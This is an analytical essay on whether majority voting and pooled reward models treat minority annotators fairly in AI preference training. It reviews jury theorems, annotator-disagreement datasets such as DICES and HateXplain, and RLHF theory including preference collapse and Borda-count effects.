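Some disagreements between annotators are about facts, such as whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. One defence of majority voting in these cases is that it is more likely to find the truth. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to a group whose members judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a chance above one half. A majority of such a group is more likely to be right than any one member, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 68 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

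The theorem gives a developer a reason to discount dissent. Suppose ten such annotators, each right 60% of the time, split 7 to 3, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The odds that the seven are right are (0.6/0.4)⁷⁻³, or about 5 to 1. When a question has a correct answer, the three have no complaint about losing, since they too presumably want the model to give that answer.

These odds hold only if the seven judged independently. If they all rely on the same textbook and always answer alike, their seven votes carry as much evidence as one, and the majority label is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single annotator. If the other three judge independently and all disagree with the seven, the odds are 9 to 4 that the three are right. If the three also share a single source, the split is in effect one against one, and the count gives no evidence about who is right.

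Correlation between votes can make a majority less accurate than one juror alone, as Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009) found for juries in which every pair of votes is equally correlated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a larger group is also more likely to be wrong if its members are wrong more often than right, but the theorem's conclusion still holds under some kinds of dependence between votes. A defender can therefore answer the objection in practice by recruiting annotators with different training and testing them on questions with known answers.

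None of this helps with the question about ageing parents. Condorcet's assumptions, as listed by Owen, Grofman and Feld, require exactly two alternatives, only one of which is correct. A developer could make the family question factual by asking which response most annotators prefer, and a majority vote would answer that correctly. But that would not settle whether the model should give everyone the advice that most people prefer.

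### What the two views share and where they part

Both sides accept that a cohesive minority can lose every contested issue, and that majority voting still produces the highest average win rate. Neither side objects to a single lost vote, or to overruling an annotator who misread the question. Some critics object to majority rule only under certain conditions. Guinier, writing about sharp racial division in elections in *Three Tests of Political Fairness*, calls majority rule unfair where it "does not promise reciprocity". Defenders who rely on cross-cutting divisions accept much the same standard and believe that majority voting usually meets it. Those who rely on May's theorem alone do not need reciprocity, because they consider each vote fair whatever happens in the others.

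The remaining disagreements are of different kinds:

| Kind | Question | Answer that supports majority voting | Answer that supports its critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Do the same annotators lose across many subjects? | Different people lose on different subjects | The same people lose on most issues that matter to them |
| Factual | Why do they disagree with the majority? | Mostly through error or carelessness | Mostly because they hold different values |
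| Technical | What does training do to the losing side's votes? | The trained model still reflects some of them | The trained model follows the majority almost everywhere |
| Technical | Can another rule give a minority some wins at an acceptable cost? | Other rules reward exaggeration or favour some other group | A proportional rule can do it with small losses to the majority |
| Moral | Can wins on one subject make up for losses on another? | Yes, so the win rate over all issues is the right measure | No, if the losses concern what people care about most |
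| Moral | Does constant defeat wrong people whose votes counted equally? | No, equal votes are all that fairness requires | Yes, people also need some real prospect of winning |

If evidence showed that different people lose on different subjects, most of the practical dispute would disappear. If it showed instead that the same people keep losing, the argument from cross-cutting divisions would fail, but someone who defends majority voting with May's theorem could still call every vote fair.

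## Whether the same annotators lose again and again

Researchers could settle the factual part of this dispute by counting how often each annotator is outvoted and checking whether those outvoted most often agree with one another. Several have done something close to one of these, but almost none have done both.

### What would show persistent defeat

The developer can calculate each annotator's loss rate if several people judged the same items and it recorded who gave each answer. An annotator's loss rate is the share of the items she judged where her answer differed from the majority label.

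Some annotators will lose more often than others by luck, so their loss rates should be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose an annotator judges 100 issues and has a 30 per cent chance of losing each one, independently of the others. The expected number of losses is 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Someone who loses 45 times is more than three standard deviations above the average, and a total that high would happen by chance to about one annotator in 900. One such person in a pool of several thousand means little, but ten in a pool of 100 would be very hard to explain by chance.

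The spread of losses across the pool also helps show whether the same annotators keep losing. If the ten annotators in the family example vote on 100 questions and every vote goes 7 to 3, the standard deviation of their losses is again about 4.6 when the losers are drawn at random, and about 46 when the same three people always lose. Real issues vary in how divisive they are, so a better baseline keeps the tally on each issue and shuffles which of its annotators were on the losing side.

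A high loss rate alone doesn't show that an annotator has a different view. Someone who picks between two responses at random loses about half the time, so 45 losses in 100 might only mean that she isn't reading them. Unlike her, a member of a persistent minority tends to lose on the same issues as other frequent losers. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 issues and lose 45 each. If their losses are unrelated, they will lose together on about 20 issues (0.45 × 0.45 × 100) and agree about half the time. If they share a view, they could lose together on all 45 and agree on everything.

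Even this check can mislead, because people who misunderstand the instructions in the same way agree with one another. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Those annotators would look like a cohesive minority, but they need clearer instructions.

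### Split votes without a fixed losing side

Much of the evidence cited against majority voting concerns how often annotators disagree, not who is outvoted. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6 per cent), all three considered the post harmful but disagreed on whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

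The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which allowed a check for careless reading. In 58 per cent of cases where two people labelled one of these borderline posts differently, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more than pairs who chose different ones. So most of these annotators probably noticed the same thing but set different thresholds for labelling it.

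This is good evidence of real disagreement, but tallies alone can't show that the same annotators keep losing. The dataset contains no demographic information, and with three annotators per post the study could not tell cultural differences from personal quirks. The annotators' identities were available, since the study trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 106 people who had labelled at least 50 training posts. It could have counted how often each of them was outvoted, but it reports no such count. The classifier was only 54.5 per cent accurate on split posts, but this reveals little about whether individual annotators are consistent, because the study averaged the 106 outputs before comparing the result with the majority label.

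Comparisons of chatbot responses raise the same difficulty. *Diverging Preferences* examined disagreements in samples from two datasets and found that length was the most common cause. Length contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in one sample and 44 per cent in the other, while errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 per cent. Someone who always prefers short answers could be outvoted as regularly as someone with unusual views about family. But the study sorted pairs of responses by cause and did not track individual annotators across pairs.

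Some losses may also matter little to the people who lose. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, labour and the use of Malay in private companies. Three participants judged three responses to each question and could accept any number of them. On 85 of the questions (79 per cent), a majority found at least two responses acceptable. If the participants had been allowed to pick only one response, many would have counted as losers even though they found the winner acceptable. Loss rates based on forced choices can therefore exaggerate how badly a minority does.

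The study also reports that individual participants matched the consensus between 71 and 100 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence that nobody was persistently in the minority, because high agreement was easy to reach. When one participant accepted a response, only one of the other two had to accept it to make a majority. Participants accepted 65 per cent of responses overall, so at least one of the other two would accept it about 88 per cent of the time even if they all judged independently.

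### How often individuals lose

The closest published figures to loss rates come from a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, who measured each annotator's agreement with the majority labels. Besides the result on disgust, they found very low agreement for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

Some of the spread in scores must be noise, because these annotators labelled only about 40 texts each. If each annotator had a 30 per cent chance of losing on any text, the standard deviation of their loss rates over 40 texts would be about 7 percentage points, so rates from 16 to 44 per cent could easily arise by chance. The study does not compare the spread with what chance would produce, or check whether the people with low scores agreed with one another.

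The paper found that White annotators had an average agreement of 0.42 with the majority labels and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. But the scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would have a higher score than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55 per cent of the time. Black annotators in this dataset lost somewhat more often on average, but far from always. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

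### A pool in which everyone judged everything

The most suitable public data for the test come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a Google project in which 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers aimed for equal numbers across racial and age groups, and released each person's answers and demographic details. They left out 19 people whose work they considered unreliable, so most analyses use the other 104.

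These removals may have hidden some annotators who were persistently outvoted. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses these conversations together with 990 others, describes how the team found unreliable annotators. The team flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly, and then inspected their answers by hand. The inspection is a safeguard, but the disagreement criterion would flag any member of a persistent minority. The team also removed more men than women (14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women).

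Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of them, mostly by saying "unsafe" where the crowd said "safe". An annotator who always applied the experts' standard would therefore have lost about 34 per cent of the votes. That is only slightly above the pool's average of about 30 per cent, so her loss rate would not have stood out. The pattern of her losses would have, because nearly all of them would have been "unsafe" votes overruled by a "safe" majority.

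Which group loses a vote can depend on whom the developer hires. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when he returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70 per cent of Black annotators and 36 per cent of White annotators called this unsafe. The majority of Black annotators won this vote, because 61 of the 104 annotators called the conversation unsafe. In a pool of 80 White and 20 Black annotators with the same opinions, only about 43 out of 100 would have called it unsafe, and the majority of Black annotators would have lost.

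In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether such gaps form a pattern. For each demographic group, they divided how much its members agreed with one another by how much they agreed with everyone else. They then shuffled the demographic details among the annotators many times to see what ratios would arise by chance. Four of the 20 groups had ratios significantly above chance: White men (1.26), Latine women (1.20), Latine annotators as a whole (1.14) and Black women (1.13). Only the result for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

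Agreement was low within every group. The highest score was 0.24 out of a possible 1, among Latine women. They also agreed with outsiders more than most groups did, so there is no reason to think they were outvoted especially often. Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with each other, and so did White women. A developer who assumed that each of these groups shared a view of safety would have been wrong about most of them.

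White men came closest to being a persistent minority, though the pool included only nine of them. On average, about 84 per cent of them gave the group's most common answer, a fair estimate of their cohesion. That answer also differed from everyone else's more often than it would for a random group of the same size, but the difference was not significant after the correction. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for the whole pool.

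The score for agreement between this group's usual answer and everyone else's was about 0.45. If both sides' usual answer was "safe" three quarters of the time, they differed on roughly a fifth of the conversations. With a cohesion of 0.84 and an opposition rate of 0.2, the win-rate formula gives 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, so the group's members would have won on about 70 per cent of all conversations. That is about the average for the pool, even though nine people could hardly ever have made their usual answer win when everyone else's differed. These rough figures suggest that the most united group in the data lost no more often than anyone else overall.

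The same method gave clearer results for world regions. In a second dataset, 4,309 annotators from eight regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. In six of the regions, annotators agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders. But the highest score for agreement within a region was only 0.14, so agreement was weak even within these groups.

### What majority labels leave out

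Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES conversations to study what majority labels leave out. A language model first marked which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot changing the subject. A program then looked for short rules, of the form "unsafe if these features occur together", that reproduced the majority labels of each demographic group and, separately, those of the whole pool. The researchers compared the two sets of rules.

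Most groups had their own rules for identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the whole pool considered safe. In a comparison between groups, annotators with a college education objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less did not. The rules that set a group apart from the whole pool explained fewer of its disagreements for women, White annotators, Gen Z and people with degrees. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their views had already shaped the majority label.

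This is direct evidence that majority labels can drop a judgement that most members of a group share. It doesn't show how united the group was, because each group's rules come from a majority vote within it, and a group that split 51 to 49 would get rules too. The method also detects only cases where a group was stricter than the whole pool, so if White men lost mainly by being more lenient, it would have missed their losses. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using their findings to predict any individual's views.

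### Do demographic details predict a person's answers?

If the annotators who are repeatedly outvoted belong to particular demographic groups, knowing an annotator's age, race or gender should help predict her labels. Two studies of the same collection of online comments seem to conflict on whether it does.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted how offensive each annotator would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model that saw only the comment was wrong by 0.88 points on average. Adding the annotator's demographic details reduced the error to 0.79, as did adding her answers to a survey about online content. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. The most useful single fact was whether she thought toxic posts were a problem, followed by her race, though neither alone gave noticeably better predictions than the comment by itself. Fleisig and colleagues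 were most interested in annotators who belonged to the group that a comment attacked, since such people are often few in the pool. For these annotators, demographic and survey information together reduced the error from 0.89 to 0.73.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) started with a model that learned from each annotator's own labels, using 5,002 annotators from the same collection. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation and, for comparison, components shared by random groups. The real groups did not improve predictions significantly over either the original model or the random groups. The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of their group.

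The two results are compatible. Fleisig and colleagues asked whether demographic details help when a developer has no record of an annotator's other answers, while Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether those details add anything when the developer has that record. Orlikowski and colleagues also left out race, the most useful demographic detail in Fleisig and colleagues' study.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader test, found demographics less useful. It combined five datasets, including the DICES conversations, with 2,614 annotators in total, and added race to the demographic details. For annotators whose other labels the model had already seen, these details helped a little, mainly for people with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education, which the model could use to identify them. An identification number helped much more. For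 new annotators, demographic details made almost no difference.

The same thing may explain part of Fleisig and colleagues' result. In their data, fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator. But giving their model each annotator's identification number made its predictions worse, which they attribute to the model's poor use of inputs that aren't ordinary text.

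So far the evidence points more to stable individual outlooks than to demographic blocs. According to the review of earlier work in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), a model given even a few of a person's answers on highly controversial material can predict that person's judgments better than a general model can. Persistent defeat requires such consistency but does not follow from it, since thousands of consistent people could each be unusual in a different way.

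Although demographics predict annotators' preferences only weakly, there could still be a persistent minority, because its members may share nothing but their preferences. People who don't think toxic posts are a problem, for example, could form a bloc with members of every race and age, and a developer who compared only demographic averages would miss it. A better way to find such a bloc is to look for people who vote alike, as researchers have done with votes on AI principles.

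### Cohesion and repeated defeat in the same people

The dataset closest in subject to the family example cannot show whether the same annotators lose repeatedly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people, many of them on controversial subjects, and links each rating to the rater's anonymous number and detailed profile. The participants came from 75 countries and included samples that matched the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. But as *PRISM-X* (2026) explains, participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four models' answers to them. People therefore seldom judged the same responses, so there is usually no majority vote that anyone could have lost.

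The other studies each measured part of what the test requires:

| Study | How often individuals lose | Whether the losers agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2021 | Measured, as agreement with majority labels | Not measured |
| *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* | Not reported, though the identities were available | Not measured |
| *Hidden Consensus* | Measured for 20 people, with three per question | Not measured |
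| *GRASP* | Not measured, but compares each group's usual answer with everyone else's | Measured for demographic groups, not for frequent losers |
| Oesterling and colleagues | Not measured, but counts conversations on which a group's majority lost | Not measured |

None of them shows a cohesive group of annotators who keep losing. The closest case is the nine White men in the DICES data, but their overall win rate was probably about average. Researchers who train reward models on groups with known preferences don't provide this evidence either, because they start with a persistent minority instead of finding one.

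The lack of proof that such groups exist is only weak evidence that they are rare, since hardly anyone has tested for them and quality control removed the most frequent dissenters from some datasets. The DICES data would now allow a test, because all 123 people judged all 350 conversations and the public files include the 19 people whom the researchers set aside. Anyone could count how often each person was outvoted and check whether the people outvoted most often were outvoted on the same conversations. A positive result would concern safety labels for provocative conversations, not the everyday comparisons that shape a model's advice about jobs and parents.

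## What training on pooled preferences does to the losing side's votes

Suppose that on family questions, 30 per cent of a developer's annotators always agree with one another and the other 70 per cent always prefer a different answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* predicts that such a minority will lose whether the developer takes majority votes or averages everyone's preferences. In its example, 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer nuanced caveats, and training on the averaged preferences produces a model that answers directly.

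Training a reward model on pooled preferences differs from majority voting because it keeps the losing answers, each of which can pull the scores a little towards the minority. This difference applies to most of what developers do, since *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that they average preferences into a single reward model and have not yet applied social choice methods to widely available models. However, the minority's influence can shrink at every stage between the label and the trained model.

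### From labels to answers

If one randomly chosen annotator judges each item, the minority supplies 30 per cent of the labels. If the developer records the majority label of a random panel of three, the minority's answer prevails only when at least two of the three belong to the minority. In a large pool this has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 per cent. With panels of five it falls to 16.3 per cent. (The ten-person pool gave about 18 per cent for panels of three, because putting one of only three dissenters on a panel leaves fewer for the other places.)

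The minority can also lose labels before anyone counts them. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a failure to consider minority preferences when ethics requires it, and points out that the failure can start with how a developer selects and instructs annotators. If the minority provides 30 per cent of single labels and quality control removes half of its members as outliers, its share falls to about 18 per cent (15 of every 85 remaining labels).

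Next, the developer fits the reward model. The gap between the two answers' scores is 0.85 with single labels, as before, 1.29 with panels of three, and 1.64 with panels of five. At this stage the objection holds up fairly well, because although the majority's answer scores higher, the size of the gap still reflects the minority's share of the labels.

The final stage can erase that information. When training the policy, the developer usually subtracts a penalty from the score for departing from the starting model, which discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the policy that scores best under this arrangement:

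π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, r(y) is the response's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the trained policy gives the minority's answer with probability 1 / [1 + exp(gap/β)].

| Labels for each item | Minority's share of labels | Score gap | Minority's answer, β = 1 | Minority's answer, β = 0.5 | Minority's answer, β = 0.1 |
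|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 30% | 0.85 | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 1.29 | 21.6% | 7.1% | 0.0003% |
| Majority of five | 16.3% | 1.64 | 16.3% | 3.7% | Below 0.0001% |

With single labels and a penalty of 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split exactly. A penalty of 0.1 raises the 7 to 3 odds to the tenth power, because the reward gap is divided by the penalty, so the policy gives the minority's answer about once in 4,800 replies. With no penalty, even a 51 to 49 split would make the policy give only the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when training all but eliminates the minority's preference.

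Even a policy that gives the minority's answer 30 per cent of the time gives it at random, not specifically to the users who prefer it. A user who shares the majority's view gets the advice he prefers seven times in ten, and a user who shares the minority's view gets hers three times in ten, which is still very different from never getting it.

### What the calculation leaves out

Starting models rarely give both answers equally often. If the starting model gives the minority's answer 10 per cent of the time, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives it only 4.5 per cent of the time. If the starting model gives it 90 per cent of the time, the trained policy gives it 79 per cent of the time, even though the minority has only 30 per cent of the labels. At β = 0.1, however, the trained policy gives it only about 0.2 per cent of the time, even from the same 90 per cent start. A minority can therefore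 benefit from its view being common in the starting model only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the trained policy close to that model.

Xiao and colleagues checked how uneven starting models are by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The starting model usually gave one response a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word or word fragment, so longer texts usually have lower probabilities. But the test compares two exact texts, and thousands of differently worded responses can give the same advice about ageing parents. A large difference in probability between two texts therefore doesn't show that the starting model strongly favours one kind of advice.

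β matters only relative to the scale of the reward scores, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models often overfit their training data, and that β may then help to correct the scale of the scores. If a reward model gives the majority's answer a lead of 1.7 where the labels justify only 0.85, setting β to 2 restores the minority's 30 per cent share. Developers can also stop training before the policy reaches the distribution that the formula describes. Xiao and colleagues think this reduces the problem without removing it, because training still moves the policy towards that distribution.

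They also cite earlier findings that language models often put more than 99 per cent of their probability on the dominant opinion. The formula predicts this when the penalty is weak, but other features of training could produce it too.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model can distinguish questions that divide people from questions that don't. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models on two datasets and scoring 500 new pairs of responses from each. When annotators had disagreed about a pair, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large as when they had agreed. This was true even for models trained on every individual label instead of majority labels.

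Training on every label did make the reward models less confident. In the dataset with four annotations per pair, when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, a reward model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for one trained on all labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. So the extra labels narrowed the gaps between responses generally but did little to distinguish the divisive pairs from the rest. This is likely because a reward model's only input is the text, which often gives few clues about whether people will disagree. A 70 to 30 split can therefore produce rewards much like those from a consensus, and the information that the objection relies on may be lost before policy training starts.

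### When the minority's favourite wins

With three or more responses, pooling can produce a result that no majority vote would. Suppose the model can answer the question about ageing parents in three ways. Response A focuses on the user's own plans, response B weighs those plans against the parents' needs, and response C focuses on duty. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Response A is most annotators' favourite and beats each of the others 60 to 40, but the reward model gives its highest score to B, the minority's favourite.

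Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score, then its scores rank the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
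|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

At the best fit, the reward model's predicted number of wins for each response, summed over all its rivals, equals the response's actual number of wins. If the two totals differed, raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, because the formula gives it a better chance against every rival. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual totals.

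In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They imply that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. A single score per response cannot reproduce all three results, and B's unanimous victory over C raises its score. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often, a policy trained with a penalty of 0.1 gives B about 95 per cent of the time. Training thus nearly eliminates A, the majority's favourite, as it did the minority's answer in the two-response case.

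This happens when the minority's favourite is the majority's second choice and the minority ranks the majority's favourite last. Response B is a compromise that everyone finds fairly good. In their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that developers can end up using the Borda count this way even if they meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The objection is therefore correct about the mathematics, since pooling is a different rule from majority voting and sometimes picks a different winner.

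### Why the minority cannot rely on this

The Borda result does not help a group whose ranking is the reverse of the majority's. If 70 per cent rank the responses A, B, C and 30 per cent rank them C, B, A, the averages are 70, 50 and 30 per cent, which is the majority's order. With only two responses, the Borda count is just a majority vote.

Even a compromise can fail if the minority is small. In the earlier example, B beats A only if the majority is smaller than two thirds. With a 70 to 30 split, A averages 70 per cent and B averages 65. If the developer adds a response D, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks just above A, A still averages 70 per cent, but B rises to 77 per cent and wins. The minority's favourite can therefore win or lose depending on whether the developer includes another response that nobody wanted.

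The scores also depend on which responses annotators compare. If they compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C, B lacks the unanimous win over C that would raise its score, and A scores highest. Developers compare responses that a model happened to produce, so they may not compare every kind with every other kind equally often.

Majority labels can also cancel the effect. When 60 per cent of the pool prefers A to B, the majority of a three-person panel prefers A about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel about 68 per cent. A needs two thirds to win, so B still wins with panels of three but loses with panels of five. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that if the developer replaces all the votes on each pair with a single majority label, the reward model ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats by a majority.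 A wins under this rule, which is called the Copeland rule. They recommend it because the standard method can fail to put a response first even if a majority prefers it to every other response. Adopting it would make the reward model follow the majority more closely, but it would also remove the one feature that helped the minority.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues also prove that when developers collect only one label for each pair, the reward model ranks a response first if it wins all its recorded comparisons. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, who may belong to the minority. The result therefore describes how the reward model treats the labels it receives, and is little evidence that those labels match what most people want.

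The theorem about Borda counts also requires a reward model that can give each response any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models whose scores are a weighted sum of a response's features, and show that these cannot always reproduce the Borda count. They also prove that such models can override majority and even unanimous preferences when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Their proof covers a broad class of training objectives, including the Bradley–Terry one, so switching to another common objective would not solve the problem. These failures do not favour minorities in particular, because a rule that can override a unanimous preference can override the minority's preference too.

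Annotators could also manipulate the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the 60 to 40 example, the majority could rank its real second choice, B, last by claiming to prefer the responses in the order A, C, B. The averages would then be 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, and A would win.

### Strong preferences in pooled data

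Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the low-income minority may miss aid they need to pay for college.

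Pooling produces this result because the Borda count uses how each person ranks the answers instead of how strongly she prefers them. As in Casella and colleagues' example of the three proposals, the minority's loss can outweigh the majority's gain, but the reward model reflects only how many people preferred each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons alone. They also warn that giving extra weight to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

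Pooled labels may still partly reflect how strongly people feel, if people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model, in which each person follows her own Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators slightly prefer response A and choose it 60 per cent of the time, while 30 per cent strongly prefer B and choose it 99 per cent of the time. Response A then gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 42 per cent of the labels, and B wins. A committed minority can therefore beat a nearly indifferent majority, as long as the majority chooses almost at random. If the majority consistently picks A for a trivial reason, such as its length, the minority loses this advantage.

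Gölz and colleagues measure how far training falls short for the average user by dividing the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by the average that training achieves. If the penalty for departing from the starting model has no effect, RLHF amounts to the Borda count, and this ratio has an upper limit that depends on how consistently people choose. Once the penalty constrains the policy, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with people's consistency, and it has no upper limit if the developer's method of pairing responses makes some pairs more likely than independent sampling would. These worst-case results concern the average user, not the minority, but they undermine the hope that pooling makes up for the minority's losses by serving people well overall.

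### Groups that give features different weights

So far the minority has disagreed with the majority on every question. In Feffer and colleagues' study of the Moral Machine, the two groups may disagree on only some questions. Each group has a vector of feature weights and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The two vectors have the same length, and the study averages them.

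Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are θ degrees apart then disagree on a share θ/180 of all choices. When the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population, the angle φ between the average and the majority's vector satisfies

tan φ = 0.3 sin θ / (0.7 + 0.3 cos θ)

The average differs from the majority's preference on φ/180 of all choices. Each choice has only two options, so the minority wins whenever this happens. The two groups disagree on θ/180 of all choices, so the minority wins φ/θ of those. When θ is 90 degrees, tan φ is 3/7, so φ is 23.2 degrees, and 23.2/90 gives the 26 per cent mentioned earlier.

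The result also holds for a Bradley–Terry reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features and learns from pooled labels. Each group's labels pull the fitted weights towards that group's vector, in proportion to the number of labels it supplies. Since the choices are spread evenly over all directions, nothing else affects the direction of the fitted weights, so they point the same way as the average. Using majority labels reduces the minority's pull from 0.3 to 0.216 with panels of three, and to 0.163 with panels of five.

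| Angle between the groups | Opposition rate | Minority's wins on contested issues, one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 17% | 12% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 13% | 9% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages show how often the reward model scores the minority's answer higher. A policy trained on those scores with a weak penalty would give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

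The minority wins a contested choice only when the difference between the outcomes' scores is more than 7/3 times as large under its own weights as under the majority's. In effect, it wins where the majority is close to indifferent. When the two groups' weight vectors are 180 degrees apart, the minority never wins. The average is then 0.7 of the majority's vector minus 0.3 of the same vector, which leaves 0.4 of it. Only the vector's direction decides which outcome wins, so the results are the same as if the minority had not taken part.

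There is also a limit to what the minority can gain by exaggerating. Whatever it reports, a 30 per cent minority can turn the average at most 25.4 degrees (the angle whose sine is 3/7) away from the majority's reported vector. If the majority reports honestly, the minority can therefore change at most 14 per cent of all choices.

The majority can cancel even this by exaggerating too, and it wins every contested case whenever the two groups settle into a stable pair of reports. Feffer and colleagues show that for a 30 per cent minority, such a pair exists only if the groups' true vectors are less than 154.6 degrees apart. At wider angles, no pair is stable because at least one group can always do better by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group don't need to coordinate for any of this, as long as each person knows how large the groups are and where the average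 points.

### Experiments with pooled reward models

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether pooling favours one group. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical responses respectively. The raters supplied 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons agreed with the concise group's choices 56.2 per cent of the time, the detailed group's 41.2 per cent and the technical group's 40.3 per cent. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majority preferences dominate.

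The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because each group had 20 raters and none was a majority. The best-served group's advantage therefore did not come from its size. The pooled reward model was also right only 46.9 per cent of the time overall, slightly worse than chance. The simulated raters followed their own group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time, so if the model had learned one group's preferences at the others' expense, it should have agreed with that group well over 56 per cent of the time.

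The test was also small. Gopinadh and colleagues set aside a quarter of the raters for it, which leaves about 240 comparisons, or 80 per group if they were evenly spread. Each group's figure would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so chance could account for much of the difference between groups. Training a separate reward model for each cluster of similar raters raised overall agreement to 67.9 per cent, which suggests that the simple reward model could learn these preferences when they did not conflict.

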